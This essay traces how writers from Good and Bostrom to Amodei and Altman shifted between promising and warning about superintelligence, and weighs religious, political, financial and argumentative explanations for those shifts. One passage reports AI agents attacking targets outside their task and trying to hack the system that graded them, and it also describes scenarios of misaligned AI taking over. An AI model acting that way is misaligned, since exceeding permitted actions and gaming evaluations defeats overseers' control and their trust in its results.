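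| Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) | Abundance | Making AI safe, then spreading access to it | Carry on, and solve the safety problems |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Extinction | Whether anyone builds it with present methods | Stop worldwide |
| Future of Life Institute, "Statement on Superintelligence" (October 2025) | Useful AI tools, but possible extinction from superintelligence | Scientific agreement on safety, and public consent | Prohibit superintelligence until both exist |

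In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", whose title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan, Dario Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 and fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He didn't expect the world to change overnight, because experiments, physical laws and human institutions would limit the pace. He said he had written little about the benefits before because market forces would deliver most of them anyway, so it was more useful to write about the risks, which people could do a lot to change. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own company.

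This is unusually direct evidence of how one writer chose his emphasis. If Amodei wrote about danger because he thought it would do more good, the number of pages he spent on it reflects how useful he thought the writing would be rather than how likely he thought a disaster was.

In "AI 2027", a fictional company automates its own research and then finds signs that its AI has the wrong goals. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and the AI eventually kills everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The forecasters recommended neither ending and wanted readers to debate the scenario. In May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

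Altman opened his essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicted that systems would produce new insights in 2026 and that robots would do useful work in 2027. In Vinge's sense of the phrase, nobody past the event horizon could make such predictions. Altman used the language of the singularity to reassure people. He thought wonders would become routine and life in the 2030s might not feel wildly different in the ways that matter most.

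Yudkowsky, who had wanted to reach the singularity "as fast as possible" in 1996, now wanted governments to make it illegal for anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted countries to impose this limit by treaty and, if necessary, by force. They argued that companies grow their AI systems by training instead of designing them, and so can't choose the systems' goals. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether careful builders can make the danger small, which he thinks is possible and they think is impossible with today's methods.

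The October statement was signed by people who agreed on little else, including Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Like Bostrom in 2014, they left open the possibility that people could one day build superintelligence safely.

### Asking for brakes

Amodei complained in January 2026 that opinion had swung too far. He said "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and given way to talk of opportunity, although the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His own hopeful essay had come out at about the time opinion shifted. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's new essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", more for its remedies than its warnings.

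Amodei distanced himself from the pessimists, saying they had a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that the pessimists had argued carefully for that conclusion. By June Amodei was more worried about governments, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

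In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US for a way to pace AI development in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that automated research would speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026) and later reached 1,171. Some signatories were in charge of the research they wanted a way to slow, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

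The July signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, though they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban, but he didn't discuss how countries might check on one another. The signatories accepted his point about competition and treated such checks as a problem people could work on.

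Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, began with the familiar promises, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and then wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons:

- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.
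- In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

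He also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compared using a pause to study their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had made a similar argument in March 2023, when it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that some safety problems appear only in powerful models.

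Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the harm done by commercial competition, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't think the companies should set their own pace. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October politicians mostly wished the company heads would talk less.

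### How "superintelligence" became an official word

The White House responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and the heads of six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

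Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI rather than Bostrom's meaning. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it includes a program that recommends films.

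The White House said it changed the name because the new one better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The word had reached the public in 2014 through a book about the end of humanity, and twelve years later a government was using it as praise. Trump conceded on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant the word in Bostrom's sense, but a ban using the order's definition would also cover the film program.

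Researchers will find the word far more often in American government documents written after September 2026, although the officials who use it may not expect anything new. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", which will add to the confusion.

Also in late September, Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale leaked. Basu reports that the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Very few companies mention the end of humanity, but the warning is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of.

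### November's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider control over the pace of development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

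The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each AI system helps build the next. It would have little effect while progress is slow and the most effect during an intelligence explosion, when the steps of the loop keep getting shorter, as in models such as Solomonoff's. Suppose a law adds 90 days to every step. A step that would otherwise take a year would take about a quarter longer, but a step that AI has cut to a week would take about fourteen times as long. Ten steps would take at least 900 days, or about two and a half years, however capable the systems become.

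The older models could keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. A company might also take many small steps that each fall below the law's threshold, and the law would not bind a laboratory in another country.

Anthropic itself delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The training delay is a sacrifice that outsiders can verify, but the AI Futures Project estimated in December, in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

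In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's appeal was coolly received outside Anthropic. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) emphasised that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day. Both accounts could be right, since rival companies were more receptive than the White House. The politics may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

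### Too reckless or too restrictive

Twelve days before the essay, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's report "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

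Some signatories work on AI safety and others want AI to advance as fast as possible. They could all sign because the statement accuses Anthropic of inconsistency, which people can object to whether they want the company to stop or just to stop complaining. The Center had used the same technique in 2023, when Amodei was among the signatories.

Amodei's defence is a "race to the top", in which a leading company that adopts good practices puts pressure on its rivals to copy them, for instance because job applicants ask about them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz thinks.

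Sacks had the opposite complaint. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing more than a year earlier, in October 2025.

The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Audits and resident evaluators cost a giant company a small share of its revenue but could ruin a small rival. A slowdown that binds everybody also tends to keep the leader in front, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have obeyed the regulations. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

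Anthropic would gain from some of its proposals and lose from others, but the documents can't show whether Amodei would have made them if he had nothing to gain.

### What changed in Amodei's and Altman's texts

Amodei's expectations seem to have changed less than his tone. In an interview in October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". He published his most hopeful essay between those two interviews. The numbers are rough and the wording differs, but they are not evidence that he stopped worrying in 2024 and started again in 2026.

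Amodei's answer to the second question has also stayed the same. In 2024 he wrote that the risks were not predetermined and that people's actions could greatly change them, and in November 2026 he wrote that they "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". But his advice has changed from building carefully to building more slowly. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Moravec and Vinge also thought that rivalry ruled out stopping, but Amodei believes that slowing down is still possible.

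Altman has changed his advice more often:

| Date | What he told the public to expect | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Regulation by all governments |
| December 2015 | Great benefit or great damage | Support for OpenAI |
| January to May 2023 | At best unimaginably good, at worst "lights out for all of us" | An agency to license powerful AI |
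| May and June 2025 | Abundance, with safety problems still to solve | No government approval before release, which he called "disastrous" |
| September to November 2026 | A singularity that had already arrived, and risks serious enough to justify slower progress | Limits on the most advanced AI |

Altman's requests often suited OpenAI. In 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, it could have complied with a licensing agency's rules more easily than most newcomers. By 2025, it faced strong competition from China and had more to lose from delays. Altman's support for limits in 2026 is harder to explain this way, unless OpenAI preferred a slower race because Anthropic was winning. But circumstances also changed each time, and someone with no stake in OpenAI might have changed their advice in response.

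It is also unclear whether Altman became more hopeful. "The Gentle Singularity" doesn't mention extinction, although he had signed a statement about it two years earlier. He may have come to think it unlikely, or he may have thought that the head of a company with hundreds of millions of customers shouldn't dwell on it. His requests may not reliably show what he believed. In March 2015 he asked governments to control the technology, but in May he told Elon Musk, his future partner, in an email that nobody could stop it and that they should build it themselves. That email is the only private message that can be compared with his early posts.

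## Why the emphasis changed: rival explanations

Self-interest could explain why Altman's requests to governments changed with his company's position, but it doesn't explain Good's change, since his 1998 note brought him no money and almost nobody saw it. Critics, historians and participants have suggested other explanations: writers inherited a religious story about the end of the world, their politics changed, they found a mistake in their own reasoning, or the intelligence explosion came closer.

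Some of these explanations aren't really rivals, because they explain different changes. Yudkowsky changed his mind between 1998 and 2002, and his institute changed its stated purpose in 2007. Attention can also shift from one writer to another without either changing his view. Someone who read Kurzweil in 2005 and Bostrom in 2014 read a promise and then a warning, but Bostrom had been worried since at least 1998, and Kurzweil was still hopeful in 2024. The reason Bostrom became worried may also be unrelated to the reason his book sold.

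### An old story with two endings

In *The Religion of Technology*, Noble (1999) traced the Western love of technology to the religious convictions that the apocalypse is near and that knowledge helps people recover what humanity lost in Eden. Noble, a historian, titled his chapter on atomic weapons "Armageddon" and his chapter on AI "The Immortal Mind". He meant the connection literally, and wrote that technology and religion "have evolved together" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*).

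Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific comparison. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular books about robots:

1. Believers feel out of place in the world. For Moravec and Kurzweil the trouble is the human body, which learns slowly and then dies.
2. They long for a perfect new world, which in these books is a virtual one.
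3. They expect new bodies to live in it, and the books offer minds copied into machines.

Even the resurrection has a counterpart. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that Moravec and Kurzweil expected future minds to simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals.

A writer who inherits a story with both a paradise and a catastrophe can switch between promise and warning without a new idea. This may be why Good could put utopia and extermination into one sentence in 1959, and why Urban drew immortality and extinction on either side of the same beam. The researcher Beth Singler gives a psychological version of this explanation, in which anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the fear (summarised by Geraci and Robinson, 2019, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*).

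Geraci's best evidence that religion matters is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rocks. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton. Japanese robotics has no story of escape from the body comparable to the Western one. The two countries differ in too many other ways for one comparison to prove that religion is the cause, but it suggests that a technical culture can produce stories other than the Western one.

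The religious explanation can't account for why Yudkowsky changed his mind between 1998 and 2002, because the Book of Revelation was the same in both years. Ali (2019) criticised Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism. These may well be part of the inheritance too, but they don't explain the timing either.

The pattern also fits the promises better than the warnings. In the ancient texts, God has settled the outcome in advance and the righteous enter the new kingdom. Kurzweil's inevitable merger is fairly close to that. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the outcome depends on a treaty, and believing the right thing saves no one. Wiener's warning about a draughts program does not describe a new world.

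Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"* questions whether religion was a cause. It argues that people probably wanted better technology anyway and then found religious reasons for it, since in a Christian culture others might have suspected them of worldliness or magic. That is plausible for a medieval monk but less so for Kurzweil, who was under no such suspicion in 2005 and wrote openly about the need for a new religion.

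### Cegłowski and the people in robes

Geraci thought his analysis held whether or not the predictions were accurate, but the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the same resemblance as a reason not to believe them. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk to programmers in Zagreb, he recalled that in 1945 American physicists had asked whether an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He then set out six premises behind Bostrom's warning, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that any AI would want to improve itself, and argued against the conclusion in two ways.

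(Roughly) Daily (2023) reprints Cegłowski's passage about clever people. He said that many believers in superintelligence were "freakishly smart" and could "argue you into the ground", and he wondered whether their arguments were right or whether very clever minds were just vulnerable to this kind of conversion. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and say a UFO will visit the earth in two years. You can take the inside view and weigh their arguments, which may be hard to answer, or take the outside view and consider how they are dressed.

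Cegłowski looked at the worry about AI risk from the outside and saw enormous stakes, a small group who thought they could save the world, and a promise of eternal life. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts that he called it "Religion 2.0". He also compared it to string theory, because he found it interesting but "completely inaccessible to experiment".

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Its main reply was that you can't predict what machines will do from psychology. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, so you have to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart. MIRI accepted that an idea's strangeness is a fair reason for initial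 doubt, but held that it should count for little once you have heard the arguments for it.

It also made a good point about how much outside views are worth. An objection that works equally well against true and false claims doesn't help you decide between them. A critic can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but pointing out a contradiction works only against the second.

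MIRI is right about that, but Cegłowski still has a narrower point. If experiments are impossible and the believers are better at arguing than you, losing the argument isn't strong evidence that you are wrong. The reply itself called the difficulty of testing predictions "a huge problem". That problem is smaller now, because by 2026 METR was estimating how much AI speeds up AI research and government testers were watching models misbehave, neither of which was possible when Cegłowski spoke.

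Like Geraci's articles, his talk doesn't explain why the emphasis changed, because cleverness and the wish to be a hero could draw a person to either version of the idea. Yudkowsky was just as clever in 1996, when he wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

### From escaping governments to needing them

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, studies what transhumanists believed about power. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes their libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the future, which range from revolutionary change, through the ethical use of enhancement technologies, to the long-term protection of intelligence and civilisation. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) connects such futures to different liberal ideas about what drives history: the free individual, the market, or a rational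 adding-up of everyone's interests over a very long time.

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces the steps in this change. Max More rejected every formal political organisation, including libertarian parties. His co-founder, Tom Bell, planned a community called Extropia in international waters, where no state could interfere. Bostrom, by contrast, wrote in 2002 that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual objections to violating a country's sovereignty. Markets wouldn't prevent it, because protecting people in the far future earns nobody money today.

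A change in politics may have changed what people were willing to say. A danger that only governments can prevent is awkward for a strict libertarian, who may be tempted to judge it small. Someone who already accepts regulation can treat the same danger as a reason for a policy. This explanation fits the difference between Bostrom and the Extropians, as well as the company statements of 2026, which make many requests to governments.

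Growing trust in governments does not explain Yudkowsky's alarm. By 2001 he was warning at length about hostile AI, but his institute still opposed regulation, and he did not propose an enforced treaty until more than twenty years later.

Transhumanists did not start out as libertarians, either. Bell and Taillandier begin with British socialists of the 1920s, among them Bernal and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who thought that remaking humanity required the end of capitalism. The hope of becoming more than human has survived under several kinds of politics, so politics probably explains people's demands better than their expectations.

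### Safety as a sales pitch

A harsher account is that transhumanists took up safety because it attracted more support than optimism did. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) makes this argument about the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. She calls it a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She describes a tactic of inoculation, in which people admit the dangers of their own project before anyone else can, to protect it from attack.

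Her most direct evidence is a 2002 strategy paper by the transhumanist James Hughes. He advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and back government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly distributed, because that would win public support. So at least one prominent member recommended a change of emphasis for tactical reasons. But Hughes's advice could not have influenced Bostrom's 1998 argument for controlling superintelligence or Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), because both came before it.

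Gleiberman also quotes the Singularity Institute's fundraising from 2002, which presented AI as a way of solving "cancer, AIDS, world hunger, poverty". The institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. This is awkward for her theory, because the institute was still raising money on the promise of AI in the year that Yudkowsky finally told himself he wasn't ready to build the machine.

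She gives a central place to a 2003 paper by Bostrom, who calculated that settling the surrounding galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He still concluded that safety should come before speed. If, for simplicity, the resources in those galaxies last a billion years, a year's delay wastes about a billionth of them. An extra 1 per cent risk of extinction wastes a hundredth on average, which is ten million times as much. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic will put caution ahead of speed, even while wanting the same future in space as the Extropians.

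Bostrom would have written much the same paper whether he was following an argument or disguising a sales pitch, so readers can't tell from the text which he was doing. His openness about his hopes for technology counts against a disguise, though. His 2002 definition of existential risk includes never becoming posthuman, and in 2015 he told a reporter it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence.

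Money is a much better explanation for how far the warnings spread. Bell and Taillandier report more than $300 million of investment in AI safety since 2015. Some of the money also helped build AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and five years later ChatGPT set off an industry-wide race. Gleiberman treats this case as typical. The case is good evidence about the effects of the funding, but it doesn't show that the donors intended a race.

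Her account also fits some people much better than others. She quotes Soares writing in 2018 that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to extinction. By 2025 he wanted governments to stop work on it everywhere. He may still hope it is built one day, but someone using fear to get AI built quickly would be unlikely to ask for a ban.

In 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the supposed shared ideology "TESCREAL", after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced this bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the people who promise utopia and the people who fear extinction share the goal of a future transformed by superhuman AI.

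This explanation has some merit, since Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More and Kurzweil all spoke at the same meeting in 2006, and Altman and Musk read the same book before founding OpenAI. But the label covers both people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to stop it, so it can't explain why someone chose one position over the other. It also hides disagreements that the participants took seriously, such as whether a superintelligence would be moral. Bell and Taillandier describe transhumanism alone as politically diverse, and Gleiberman concedes in a footnote that effective altruists hold varied views. Wiener and Joy, who gave two of the clearest early warnings, don't belong in the bundle.

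### Who gains if it is inevitable

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, O'Sullivan examines the companies' interests rather than the movement's. He asks who benefits when people believe that superintelligence is inevitable. A company that warns of catastrophe can present itself as humanity's reluctant guardian, a role that requires a lot of investment and very little regulation. It can also argue that moving fast is safer than being cautious, because its rivals might be more careless.

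Altman's email to Musk in May 2015 illustrates this well. O'Sullivan's own example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission had always been about profit. The episode shows who had power over the company, but it is weaker evidence of what people there believed, since an employee could sincerely fear superintelligence and still trust Altman more than the board.

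Explanations based on self-interest can't be tested if they count both warnings and promises as marketing. Warnings attract donors and make a product sound powerful, while promises attract customers and investors. A useful explanation has to predict which of the two a company will choose. One might expect the leader in a race to favour rules that slow everybody down and its challengers to oppose them. Altman's requests in 2023 and 2025 roughly match that prediction, but his support for limits in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead, doesn't.

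Two details in the essay have problems. O'Sullivan says that von Neumann, in Ulam's recollection, spoke of machines improving their own design, but Ulam's sentence doesn't mention this. He also argues that forecasts of human-level AI always put it five to twenty years away, near enough to justify investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account. That was a fair complaint about many older forecasts, but less than a year after the essay, the AI Futures Project expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027, which is soon enough to hold the forecasters to account if they are wrong.

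### A mistake in the reasoning

Participants usually give a simpler explanation, saying they thought about it and found they had been wrong. Yudkowsky's change of mind is the best example. In December 1998, before he changed his mind, Bostrom raised the objection with him that a mind might know what is good without wanting it. Yudkowsky gained little by conceding the point, because his institute's purpose was to build AI and he had to admit that he shouldn't build it yet.

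People would rather say that an argument changed their mind than that a donor or a friend did, so their accounts need checking against older documents. In Yudkowsky's case, the documents support the outline of his account, though he left Bostrom out of it.

Argument alone explains much less about everybody else. Goertzel read *Creating Friendly AI*, praised it and went on trying to build AI. Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical defence would stop a hostile superintelligence, but stayed an optimist. If the arguments could convert any careful reader, they should have converted these two. Published AI researchers gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome in 2023 as in 2016, although the arguments had become far better known.

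Most of the reasoning had also been in print for decades. In 1960 Wiener described a machine that pursues the wrong purpose, and in 1984 Minsky combined that danger with self-improvement. Something besides the argument must explain why so few people acted on it until the 2000s.

### Distant dreams and near dangers

Perhaps people who dream about a distant event become careful once it is close. Amodei gave a similar explanation of his own position, saying that a pause made little sense with the weak models of 2023 but a good deal of sense in 2026. Kaufman reread Good's paper days after forecasters had predicted the explosion for 2027, and found its first sentence alarming.

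If nearness were the main cause, requests for caution should become more common as the expected date gets closer:

| Writer | How far off it seemed | What the writer asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Up to a thousand years | Nothing |
| Good, 1965 | Within 35 years | Build it early |
| Good, 1970 | About 23 years | Discuss safeguards first |
| Vinge, 1993 | 12 to 37 years | Amplify human intelligence |
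| Kurzweil, 2005 | 24 years to human-level AI | Narrow limits on research, no bans |
| Amodei, 2024 | Perhaps 2 years | Build carefully and share the benefits |
| Altman, June 2025 | Already under way | Carry on, and solve the safety problems |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Already speeding up | Slow down |

Amodei's two entries and Good's entries fit this explanation, but the table shows no steady trend overall. Two of the most hopeful company essays came out when their writers thought the intelligence explosion was imminent, and Vinge worried about human extinction when he thought the explosion was still decades away.

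The AI Impacts surveys are a better test, because many researchers answered the same questions. Nearly all the growth in support for safety research came between 2016 and 2022, when the date researchers expected for human-level AI hardly changed. In 2023 that date became much earlier, but support stayed almost level. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if support grew because AI seemed nearer, unless researchers take several years to react to their own forecasts.

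The American public did become more worried soon after ChatGPT came out. Using a chatbot on your own phone may make AI feel near in a different way than a forecast does. Researchers already knew roughly what such systems could do, so ChatGPT shocked them less. If so, nearness mostly worries people who had given AI little thought, and it does so more through their experience with AI than through predicted dates.

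### What documents can establish about causes

Old texts are useful for ruling out causes. If a writer was already worried in 1998, a 2015 grant didn't cause his worry. Texts can also show who had read whom, and whether a statement was meant for the public or for a friend. They can't show what would have happened otherwise, such as whether Yudkowsky would have changed his mind without Bostrom's objection.

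One way to weigh these explanations is to compare two people who were alike in most respects. In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to the same mailing list, hoped for a posthuman future and had no institute to protect. Bostrom wanted to control a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thought that was a mistake. They differed mainly in whether they expected a very intelligent mind to be good, which suggests that arguments about that question shaped their positions. This isn't proof, because Bostrom was a trained philosopher and Yudkowsky a self-taught nineteen-year-old, and their backgrounds could also explain the disagreement.

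In March 2015 Altman asked governments to regulate AI, and two months later he told Musk that it was almost certainly unstoppable. AI was no nearer in May, no important new argument had appeared, and his religion and politics had presumably not changed. But he now had a project to propose and a different reader. Interest and audience therefore look like better explanations of this change than any of the others, although he may have privately doubted all along that regulation would work.

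When several causes are each necessary, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed, just as nobody can say how much of a fire is due to the wood and how much to the air. Good and Bostrom both wrote in 1998 that superhuman machines might mean the end of humanity, and the quality of their reasoning had little to do with which of them was heard. Good's note lay among his papers until 2013. Bostrom had a movement to argue with, a university that gave him an institute in 2005, donors who paid for it, and by 2014 a public that had begun to notice AI. His warning needed an argument before anyone could fund it, but without the funding and the audience it might have stayed in a mailing-list archive.
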